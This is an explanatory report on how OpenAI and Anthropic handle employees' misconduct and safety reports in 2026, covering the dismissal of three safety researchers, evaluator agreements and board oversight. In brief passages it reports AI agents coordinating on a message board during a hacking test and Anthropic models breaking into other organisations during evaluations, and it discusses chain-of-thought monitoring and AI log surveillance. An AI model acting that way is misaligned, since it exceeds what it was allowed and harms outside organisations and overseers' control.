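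A misconduct report can go to a manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, the security investigations team or the hotline. OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to an investigation team, which collects documents and interviews the people involved. The investigator discusses the findings with departments such as HR and then reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome", including any discipline.

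The reporter should receive an update within 30 days of reporting, barring extenuating circumstances. For complaints about retaliation, discrimination or harassment, OpenAI may also contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether they have suffered for reporting. These time limits are considerably shorter than the EU directive's.

OpenAI prefers that staff raise safety concerns in the ordinary course of research and product launches, because judging them takes a lot of context. Anyone who is uncomfortable doing that, or who thinks an issue needs more attention, can go to Compliance or the hotline. Compliance then reviews the concern with "relevant subject matter experts". It may conclude that the right people have made or are making the decision, or it may escalate the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

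The review is not a formal investigation, and OpenAI sets out the time limits only for misconduct reports. OpenAI tells someone who raises a safety concern through the hotline when the review has ended, but sets no deadline for doing so. It may well apply the same limits to both kinds of report in practice. If it doesn't, the researcher would have a firmer right to an update on a misconduct report, such as one about a colleague's expenses, than on a safety concern about an untested model.

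The safety review is meant to find out whether the right people decided the matter with enough information. If the officer who approved the release relied on a summary that wrongly listed the skipped test as complete, the officer lacked information, and Compliance should escalate. Compliance could also usefully have asked on 27 June whether the on-call staff who let OpenAI's hacking test continue were the right people to decide that, since their department's leaders didn't yet know about the agents' message board.

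The same question works badly when executives knew the facts and took the risk anyway. If they had read the warnings about a model and released it, Compliance could conclude that the right people had made an informed business decision, and close the review without anyone judging whether the decision was safe. One argument for this approach is that a compliance team has no special ability to judge a model's risks, and a company can't reopen every decision that a researcher dislikes. But staff with the gravest concerns must then depend on Compliance to escalate a decision that might pass Compliance's own test.

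The safety review also lacks the explicit check for conflicts of interest that OpenAI promises for misconduct reports. The obvious expert to consult about the missing hacking test is whoever runs those tests, and the policy doesn't require Compliance to find someone else.

### Who does what at OpenAI

The policy gives most of the work on safety concerns to Compliance and divides misconduct cases among several departments.

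| Department or body | Misconduct reports | Safety concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Runs the hotline; can lead an investigation | Tracks and reviews each concern; decides with experts whether to escalate it |
| Legal | Can receive a report; a security legal team can lead an investigation | No stated role |
| Security | Can receive a report; can lead an investigation | No stated role |
| Employee Relations and HR | Can receive a report; often help to investigate and discuss the findings | No stated role |
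| Safety leadership, including the Safety Advisory Group | No stated role | May advise as experts; the group may receive an escalated concern |
| The board | Its Audit Committee may receive notice of serious allegations | Its Safety and Security Committee may receive an escalated concern |

Legal no longer appears in the safety column, which is a large change from 2024. Legal's removal may be less complete than it looks, because lawyers could still direct a review informally, or the head of Compliance could report to the general counsel. OpenAI doesn't name the head of Compliance or specify who that person reports to in the policy or its announcement, and neither detail appears to be public.

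The reporting line matters for the reasons that American prosecutors and the health care inspector general have given. It also matters in Europe because the whistleblowing directive requires impartiality. In the policy's appendix for EU staff, OpenAI calls Compliance the "impartial function" that oversees the handling of reports, but outsiders can't assess that claim without knowing whom the head of Compliance answers to.

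If the Safety Advisory Group had recommended the release in question, escalating the concern to it would create another conflict of interest, because its members would have a reason to defend their advice. The board committee would then be a better recipient, but the policy leaves the choice to Compliance and its experts.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's assessment

In January 2026, AIWI compared the new policy with its criticisms of the old one and judged that OpenAI had at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. Those three covered the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for safety concerns, and the commitments to reply by a certain date. AIWI had discussed its criticisms with OpenAI's leaders beforehand, but the company told AIWI that it was already revising the policy, so AIWI may not have caused the changes.

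AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published, though most of OpenAI's main competitors had published none. AIWI's assessment was preliminary and based only on the policy's text.

The policy includes a link to SB 53 and to the California attorney general's page for whistleblowers. AIWI found that the policy met the law's main requirements, but identified four commitments connected with SB 53 that OpenAI doesn't make:

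- monthly updates during an investigation
- quarterly reports to officers and directors
- a yearly notice to staff of their rights
- a separate route for reports about senior leaders

Omitting these from the policy doesn't break the law, since OpenAI could be doing all of them without saying so. Staff would still benefit from seeing them in writing, because an employee who has heard nothing for two months after the first update can't tell from the policy that the law may entitle her to more.

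OpenAI goes further than the law requires by opening its hotline to everyone, not only covered employees. AIWI takes this as a sign that OpenAI regards all its staff as covered employees. That may be too hopeful, because a company can let people use a hotline without conceding anything about their legal status. If a product engineer reported a lawful but dangerous release and lost her job, a court would apply the law's definition, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that she didn't meet it.

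AIWI's other objections concern disputes between OpenAI and the reporter. OpenAI doesn't state that its promise against retaliation is legally binding, and American employment contracts usually let the company dismiss people at will. It also doesn't promise not to use legal privilege to withhold discussions about a report in a retaliation case. A reporter who disagrees with the result has no right of appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. Only the EU appendix requires OpenAI to get the reporter's consent before revealing their identity, unless the law requires disclosure.

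### The three dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff who had worked closely with outside organisations. They describe their jobs in a letter to the company's safety bodies, which they published in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before giving an answer. He was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, during the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni also worked on chain-of-thought monitoring, tested models for misalignment, and helped with the same investigation. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

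The fullest account of the events before the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. During the summer, Balesni drafted a proposal for AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

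OpenAI staff also disagreed about how much METR should see in the Hugging Face investigation. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property, according to OpenAI. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry, and METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records for it. Korbak talked to Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack workspace and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

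On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source. Its security investigators questioned the three researchers, among others. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators asked to see the researchers' personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

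When news of the dismissals broke on 1 October, OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It told Huo that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. The researchers say they received no written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

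Each gives a different account of what OpenAI told them in person. Wang's fullest reply is in her posts on X, as quoted by Financial Express.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR; contact with a third party through channels OpenAI hadn't approved | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property | He never shared OpenAI's intellectual property |
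| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive at once |

The three explanations are compatible, because OpenAI could have had a different complaint against each person. But they are hard to reconcile with the company's public statements. OpenAI says it had no objection to Wang's inbox access in itself. It also says that Signal wasn't an approved channel, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak replies that disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which may be true, but he could still have broken a company rule.

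### The letter of 8 October and OpenAI's reply

The researchers addressed their open letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. Compliance can escalate safety concerns to the first two, so the researchers could have reached those bodies through Compliance while they were still employed.

The fired researchers denied being the source for The Information's story. They also denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs allowed, and wrote that they had coordinated these contacts with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along in the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak believed he was following them.

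thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reproduces the letter's three recommendations. OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers continue to talk openly with outside researchers. The letter also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This was probably the most useful request, since OpenAI could grant it without admitting anything about the dismissals.

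OpenAI replied on 9 October in a note that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. The company said its investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It denied dismissing the three for raising safety concerns or speaking out, and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It said it would still be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and agreed that companies should preserve people's ability to monitor models.

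Korbak says he lost his job because he had spent months warning colleagues that OpenAI was losing that ability. Balesni believes the three were punished for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests (Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI may have valued their warnings, as it claims, and also found a serious breach. It is also possible that it enforced its rules more strictly against people who had become inconvenient. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI has not published the messages or documents it relied on.

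OpenAI has plausible reasons to keep them private. It may owe the researchers confidentiality, and anything it published could become evidence in a lawsuit or reveal more of the information it was trying to protect. But its silence also means that other researchers may not know what the three did wrong, so they can't be sure of avoiding it. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns, though he has an interest in saying so.

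Earlier dismissals add to the suspicion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that the company fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first to leave under suspicious circumstances. Both accounts come from people who lost their jobs, and they don't show why OpenAI dismissed anyone in 2026. Staff deciding whether to report something will still consider them, as AIWI advises.

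### From late October to December

On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They set a deadline of 13 November, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an answer.

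The members of Congress also raised a case that tests the policy more directly. The New York Times had reported that executives dismissed employees' complaints about weak oversight of model testing. The members wrote that two employees had given these warnings months before the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI hadn't mentioned the warnings when it replied to an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

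If the report is accurate, the two employees followed OpenAI's recommendation by raising the problem in the normal course of work, and the executives heard it before deciding. If the employees had then gone to Compliance, it could have found that the executives had known of the objection when they made a business decision. If Compliance had also examined whether the executives understood what unmonitored agents could do, the matter might have reached the Safety and Security Committee. The policy would allow either kind of review.

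The dispute also overlapped with negotiations about outside evaluators. On 12 September Altman had promised to match Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators with employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said these evaluators would have "deep access" to material such as unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, and that the agreements supported its commitments under the White House accord on AI.

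The researchers had warned that OpenAI might use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but the agreement shows that the work will continue. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise, because they are short pilots with no access to Slack and limits on whom the evaluators can talk to. All three researchers also see them as a retreat from the promise. METR will study misaligned behaviour in one large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so a skipped test would still probably come to light only if an employee reported it.

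Under its terms, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from having a researcher's mistaken remark published, but it also means that an employee who tells Apollo about a missing test can't count on the public hearing of it unless Apollo finds the gap in the records.

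California sued OpenAI over the agent incidents in the same week as the agreements. The suit concerns the company's safeguards and disclosures, so a judgment might not establish why the three researchers lost their jobs.

### Where the policy draws the line

The Raising Concerns Policy treats the same information very differently depending on who receives it.

| Recipient | Position under the policy |
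|---|---|
| A manager, Compliance or the hotline | Protected, if the report is in good faith |
| A regulator, the police, Congress or the California attorney general | Protected, if in good faith, with no need to tell OpenAI first |
| An outside evaluator, within what OpenAI has authorised | Not a breach, but the policy doesn't explain what counts as authorised |
| An outside evaluator, beyond what OpenAI has authorised | Can count as misconduct |
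| A journalist | Can count as misconduct, though EU law protects some public disclosures |

METR belongs in the two rows on outside evaluators. It is a private nonprofit with no power to enforce the law, so the promise about reports to outside authorities doesn't extend to it. The policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct, along with using communication channels that OpenAI hasn't approved. Korbak would have had OpenAI's written promise of protection if he had complained to the California attorney general about METR's limited access. If he had complained to METR instead, his position would have depended on whether his role as its contact covered the disclosure.

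Much of the dispute therefore depends on what OpenAI had authorised. Korbak was METR's official contact, and Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt about his proposal. But that permission would not by itself cover other subjects or the use of Signal. The line is especially hard to draw with Greenblatt because he worked for one outside organisation, assisted another with an investigation that OpenAI had approved, and campaigned publicly on the design of models. A message to him could be part of the job or a breach, depending on its subject and the rules OpenAI had given the sender.

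The policy doesn't contain those rules. It lists unauthorised disclosure only as an example of misconduct and leaves the details to other company policies. By comparison, under Anthropic's new agreement with METR, staff are to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architecture. An employee can follow a rule like that without guessing what an investigator will think later.

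American law makes a similar distinction to OpenAI's policy. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who explained that California generally protects people who report to the government or within their company, but not those who report to private organisations or the press. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to an outside AI safety group, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He declined to judge the dismissals without knowing what the researchers had shared.

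There is a good argument for Bullock's position. A public authority has legal duties and answers to elected officials, whereas a private evaluator can hire from competitors, lose documents or campaign on the issues it studies. If any group interested in AI safety could lawfully receive trade secrets, companies could hardly keep them secret. The main objection is that regulators may not understand what they receive. METR and Redwood could analyse tens of thousands of agents' messages, but few public offices could. A researcher may therefore have to choose between a recipient the law recognises and one competent to examine the danger.

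The researchers' complaints inside OpenAI may give them a stronger legal argument than their contact with METR. Korbak says he warned internally about losing the ability to monitor models. SB 53 could protect that warning if he was a covered employee, warned the right person, and reasonably believed that the loss created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If he showed that the warning contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would presumably have to defend itself with the evidence it has so far withheld. OpenAI denies that his warnings played any part in the dismissal.

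The case also exposes a problem with Security's two jobs. The security investigations team is one of the places where staff can report misconduct, and it also asked the researchers for their phones. Investigating leaks is legitimate, but an employee's phone may also hold messages to a lawyer, a regulator or a colleague who reported something anonymously. OpenAI promises that it can't use the hotline's metadata to identify people, but the policy has no rule about what investigators may look for, or must ignore, on a personal phone.

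In its reply of 9 October, OpenAI didn't say whether Compliance or the board's Audit Committee had reviewed the dismissals before they took effect. Korbak says the head of safety told him he was no longer trusted. If he had been criticising decisions made by the safety leadership, an independent review could have detected a reprisal or given OpenAI a credible answer to the charge without making the evidence public. The policy provides for investigating complaints of retaliation after it happens, but it doesn't require an independent review when OpenAI dismisses someone who has recently raised a safety concern.

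## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and its reporting policy

OpenAI gives most of the work on safety concerns to its compliance department. Anthropic relies more on a technical executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer. This officer carries out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, and also receives reports from employees who think the company has broken the policy.

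### The officer's duties

In version 3.4 of the RSP, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic makes the officer responsible for overseeing the policy and making sure the work has enough resources. The officer proposes changes to the policy, approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, and checks that major contracts are consistent with it. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

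The officer's most important regular task is probably approving the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. Anthropic's experts draft the report and invite criticism from other staff. The officer and the chief executive then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They must send the staff's criticism to the board along with the report, so the directors can see objections that the executives rejected.

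Jared Kaplan was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in December 2025, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). He is also a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, according to AI Productivity. When he took the post, AI Productivity reported that the company was hiring a Head of Responsible Scaling. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder.

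### The conflict of interest

Kaplan would fail a version of the EU's conflict-of-interest test if he judged a report about a release he had approved, and his power to interpret the policy makes the conflict worse. Anthropic explains in the RSP that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has become dangerous, so it asks for a strong argument that the model is safe instead of a fixed list of tests. This is sensible because tests go out of date quickly, but people can then reasonably disagree about whether a missing test breaks the policy, and the officer has to settle the disagreement.

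In a review of the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had replaced some of the tasks that the policy specified. Some evaluations also left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, which can make the model look safer than it is. The company decided that all of these lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It was probably right about the three-day delay. But it judged its own breach and then relaxed the rule it had broken, so a sceptical employee might expect it to treat a breach she reported the same way.

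Kaplan also has a large financial stake in Anthropic. He held about 242 million Class A shares at the end of September 2026, possibly including some stock options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At $83 each, the price at which Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, they would be worth about $20 billion. If delaying a release lowered the share price by 1%, he would lose about $200 million on paper. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens his incentive to avoid delays but doesn't remove it.

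Anthropic applies a much stricter rule to the outside experts who review its Risk Reports. Neither they nor their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. Hardly any senior employee could meet that standard, so demanding it of the officer would be unreasonable. But the reasons for the rule apply just as well to an employee who has to decide whether a colleague's complaint is right.

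### The two versions of the reporting policy

Under the RSP in force in May 2025, Anthropic promised a process for staff to anonymously report possible noncompliance to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It published the detailed reporting policy in December 2025, becoming the second major AI company, after OpenAI, to publish one. AIWI credited it with being the first to do so without pressure from regulators or a scandal.

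Under the December version, reports went to the officer by default, or to Anthropic's president if they were about the officer's own behaviour. Staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. The policy also seemed to let research partners and evaluation organisations use the channel, though AIWI wanted to confirm the extent of their access. Anthropic promised to check compliance through monitoring and through internal and external reviews.

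Anthropic issued a new version of the reporting policy to staff in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. According to Anthropic, the revision added reporting channels, let employees ask informally about possible violations, and aligned the policy with version 3.0 of the RSP. The current RSP sets out the main rules on who receives reports, and its change log lists no revision to them since February.

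| | December 2025 policy | Rules in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary report | Goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer by default | Staff have a choice that includes the officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer |
| Report about the officer | Goes to the president | At least one recipient must be a board member |
| Anonymous reports | Allowed | Allowed |
| Informal inquiries | No separate route | Allowed |

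In the RSP, Anthropic now promises to investigate reports promptly, take corrective action in proportion to any breach it confirms, and document what it finds. It also promises to protect people who make reports from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company couldn't substantiate. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public.

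An informal inquiry may not trigger any of these duties because it isn't a report. If the researcher in the skipped-test example asks a colleague on the safety team whether a release needed a hacking test, and the colleague says no, the board might never hear that she asked. Asking informally is still useful because it lets someone who is unsure of the rules check them without starting an investigation. But anyone still worried after getting an answer should put the concern in writing and say that it is a report.

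The RSP also does not specify which department manages a case or what lawyers and human resources staff do. An integrity or compliance team would be a natural case manager, because it could keep a complete record and check whether the chosen recipient had a stake in the outcome. Lawyers could advise on whether the breach also broke the law, and human resources could handle discipline or a complaint of retaliation. None of these departments would need to decide whether a model was safe. Separating the roles would achieve very little, though, if the case manager answered to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

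### What the policy leaves out

The reporting policy covers suspected breaches of the RSP and isn't a general whistleblowing policy. In December, AIWI noted that Anthropic handled other misconduct and violations of law under unpublished policies. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employee who reports fraud or a privacy violation gets the same choice of recipients.

The limit matters even for safety. In its Transparency Hub, a web page about its practices, Anthropic (2026) explains that the RSP remains its voluntary policy and that it complies with SB 53 and other rules through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The risk thresholds in the current RSP concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research, while Anthropic assesses hacking, among other risks, under the compliance framework.

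A missing hacking test at Anthropic might therefore breach the compliance framework but not the RSP. In that case, Anthropic's published reporting policy might not apply to the researcher's complaint, even though California would treat this breach more seriously than a breach of a voluntary policy. Anthropic presumably has a separate SB 53 channel for such complaints, but reporting would be much simpler for staff if the published policy covered both frameworks.

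According to the Transparency Hub, staff have three main ways to raise safety concerns.

| Route | What it is for |
|---|---|
| An emergency alert and response system | Incidents involving potentially harmful uses of Anthropic's services |
| A general forum | Suggestions for improving safety |
| An anonymous channel | Possible violations of the company's commitments under the RSP |

A researcher's concern that a fully tested model could help someone make a biological weapon would seem to belong in the general forum, which Anthropic doesn't describe as anonymous. If an engineer had noticed in April 2026 that Anthropic's models were breaking into other organisations during evaluations, they would also have had trouble choosing a channel. The models weren't harming anyone through a customer's use of the service, and the behaviour might not have broken the RSP. The emergency system would probably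 have been the best choice, but employees shouldn't have to guess which channel to use.

It is also uncertain whether the law protects employees who internally report RSP noncompliance. Anthropic treats these reports as legally protected from retaliation, but AIWI couldn't tell which law it had in mind. Breaking a voluntary policy isn't necessarily illegal, but SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee would therefore have a stronger claim if Anthropic had publicly described a test that never happened.

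In the RSP, Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. This avoids part of OpenAI's 2024 dispute with its staff, but researchers would still have to keep technical secrets.

### The skipped test under each version

Suppose Anthropic's latest Risk Report lists the hacking test as complete. The test would then fall under the RSP, because the report has to document the evidence behind the company's assessment. On 1 March the researcher reports that she can't find any results from the test.

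Under the December 2025 policy, the researcher's report goes to Kaplan, who approved both the release and the Risk Report. He may be embarrassed by the mistake and order the test that afternoon, or he may decide that another evaluation covered the same risk. She can't easily judge that explanation, and he may be the only other person who has seen her report.

She could avoid Kaplan by complaining about his conduct, but she would then have to accuse a co-founder of misconduct when she knows only that a file is missing. The complaint would go to Daniela Amodei, the president, who also chairs the board. Her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, approves Risk Reports together with Kaplan, so Daniela Amodei would also be examining her brother's decision.

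The 2026 rules are better for the researcher. She can choose another executive without accusing anyone, and the board should hear about her report in the next quarterly update whatever the investigation finds. The board should hear promptly if the investigation confirms that the test was missing and that this created a material safety risk.

But the RSP doesn't require anyone to tell the researcher the result. If she were a covered employee and her report fell under SB 53, the law would entitle her to monthly updates. Otherwise she might have to wait up to six months for the next Risk Report to learn what happened.

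She may also find it harder to notice a problem. Until July 2026 Anthropic promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, while other staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi, so 200 would be about 4%. Leaks are a reasonable worry, but if only the full version described the missing test, fewer people could spot the mistake and it would be easier to guess who had reported it.

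### Why a technical officer should receive reports

The best reason to send reports to Kaplan is that he is likely to understand them. Anthropic's first-year review described evaluations that lacked standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. An ordinary compliance officer could have confirmed that the team ran each evaluation on time and still missed this problem, because recognising it requires knowing how a good evaluation works. A scientist would see that a low score is weak evidence of safety when the test lacks those techniques.

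Kaplan also has the authority to act on a report himself. An officer who sees every report can notice when several small problems have the same cause. If one employee reports a late evaluation and another reports missing results from a different model, Kaplan might realise that the testing team needs more people. Since he is responsible for the team's resources, he could address the shortage.

Anthropic could ask the Responsible Scaling Officer for the technical facts and let someone else decide what they mean, so he would not have to judge his own approvals.

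### How much the choice of recipient helps

Letting staff choose who receives a report solves the problem if the second executive is independent and willing to disagree with Kaplan. The RSP requires only that one of the other recipients doesn't report to Kaplan. The chief executive would qualify, although he approves Risk Reports with Kaplan and would have the same reason to defend them.

Even if the researcher reports to an executive who had no part in the release, Kaplan may still decide the most important point of her complaint, because as Responsible Scaling Officer he has the authority to interpret the RSP. Suppose she sends her report to the chief financial officer, who asks Kaplan whether the RSP required the hacking test. If he says it didn't, the chief financial officer would need unusual confidence to overrule him on a technical matter.

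The rule for reports about the officer has a similar weakness. At least one recipient must be on the board, but that person doesn't have to be independent of management. Daniela Amodei is a director, so Anthropic could satisfy the 2026 rule by sending the report to the same person as before. The RSP also doesn't expressly stop Kaplan from receiving a copy. Anthropic may well exclude him in practice, but it could easily put this in writing.

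The researcher may also send the report to Kaplan because he knows the most about the test, so someone else should check whether each report involves him and reassign it if necessary. An independent director could make the final decision in those cases after hearing from Kaplan and another technical expert. That director should also settle any dispute about what the RSP required.

Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to assess whether it followed the RSP's main procedures. It also previously gave the evaluator METR information about use of the reporting channel for a review of the policy. A reviewer could compare the reports with the company's responses and ask who made each decision. But the annual review covers only procedure, so the reviewer might confirm that Anthropic investigated the researcher's report promptly without considering whether the answer was right. The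 review could also come almost a year after the release.

### AI systems and internal reports

The RSP's reporting process is for "Anthropic staff", and the policy contains no route for AI models to raise concerns. However, it includes a plan to collect logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, training that departs from Anthropic's published principles, and worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems.

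Such a system could catch a skipped test within hours, before a researcher happened to look for the results. The RSP doesn't specify who would receive the alert. If the alert went only to the team that ran the tests, or only to Kaplan, the conflict of interest would be the same as with a human reporter, but an AI system might have no one else to alert.

The logs could also make anonymous reporting harder. They might show that the researcher opened the test folder on 28 February, the day before an anonymous report arrived. Anthropic legitimately needs to watch for employees who steal or misuse its models, but it should bar investigators from using the logs to identify someone who reported a safety problem. OpenAI's policy has a similar gap for searches of employees' phones.

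### The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can elect most of its directors. The trust gained more influence over safety decisions in 2026. Since April, it has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly on new models, their risks and their safeguards.

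The trust's strongest power applies when Anthropic admits that AI is creating a high level of risk but wants to go ahead, and a major reason is that competitors are creating similar risks anyway. Both the board and the trust must then approve the Risk Report, and the officer and the chief executive can't approve it alone.

However, the RSP doesn't name the trust as a recipient of employees' reports, and only the board receives the quarterly updates on noncompliance. Trustees could therefore approve a Risk Report without knowing that someone had challenged it. They receive the staff's comments on the draft, which might include the same objection, but a researcher who finds a missing test after approval would be too late to comment on the draft.

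The trust would be a good alternative recipient for reports about the founders. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, receives a fixed fee, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), so he wouldn't earn more from an early release. The trustees don't run the company and might need an outside expert to explain a hacking test, but they can already ask for external reviews.

The trust's power to act on a bad answer is less clear. It elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* adds that it can't appoint or remove one of the four without the consent of the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. The founders also control 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder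 matters, including the election of the other three directors, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that power. Kaplan therefore has a say in choosing some of the people who supervise him. thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if they had the employees' support.

The board's safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to a Reuters article carried by KSL. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis and previously led its drug development, so he should understand why a missing safety test matters, even if he needs help with the details of machine learning. Liddell is a former official in the Trump White House. Neither is a founder of Anthropic, so a complaint about Kaplan would be better sent to them than to Daniela Amodei.

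Narasimhan also chairs the compensation committee, so if he learned that an executive had punished someone for reporting a problem, he could take that into account when the committee considered the executive's pay. But the RSP refers only to the board and doesn't give the safety and risk committee a role in handling reports. Anthropic could improve the process considerably by sending every complaint about the officer to that committee, with a copy to the trust.

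### The prospectus and the stock market listing

The cover of Anthropic's October prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), lists two outside law firms and four people at Anthropic who should receive copies, but doesn't give the four people's titles. The Reuters and Financial Express accounts focus on directors, votes and pay, and don't identify Anthropic's compliance chief or head of internal audit.

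Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Because the trust can elect most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" and is exempt from some Nasdaq rules. It used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee, which would otherwise need independent members.

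The exemption doesn't cover the audit committee, so staff should still get its confidential channel for accounting complaints. Anthropic could also let the committee receive reports about the RSP, although the safety and risk committee seems better suited to them.

The listing may also make colleagues less sympathetic to someone who reports a problem. According to The Tech Portal, most existing shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days, and the founders can't for up to 365. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. If the researcher's report delayed a release in those months and the share price fell, many of her colleagues would lose money on shares they couldn't yet sell. Anthropic therefore has good reason to watch for subtle retaliation by other employees, as well as for dismissals and bad performance reviews.

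Internal audit could be another check on the officer, but Nasdaq, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, doesn't require listed companies to have an internal audit function. Anthropic has a separate reason to create one because it signed the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for that kind of assurance. An auditor could compare the tests listed in each Risk Report with the actual results.

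## What is known about Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other developers

Outsiders know much less about the channels at other developers, because most of them keep their reporting policies private. The available evidence comes from codes of conduct, safety frameworks and the companies' own answers to a survey. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine leading developers on this evidence, collected up to 3 June. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a public whistleblowing policy. It also surveyed all nine about their reporting arrangements, and five responded: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai.

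### Google DeepMind

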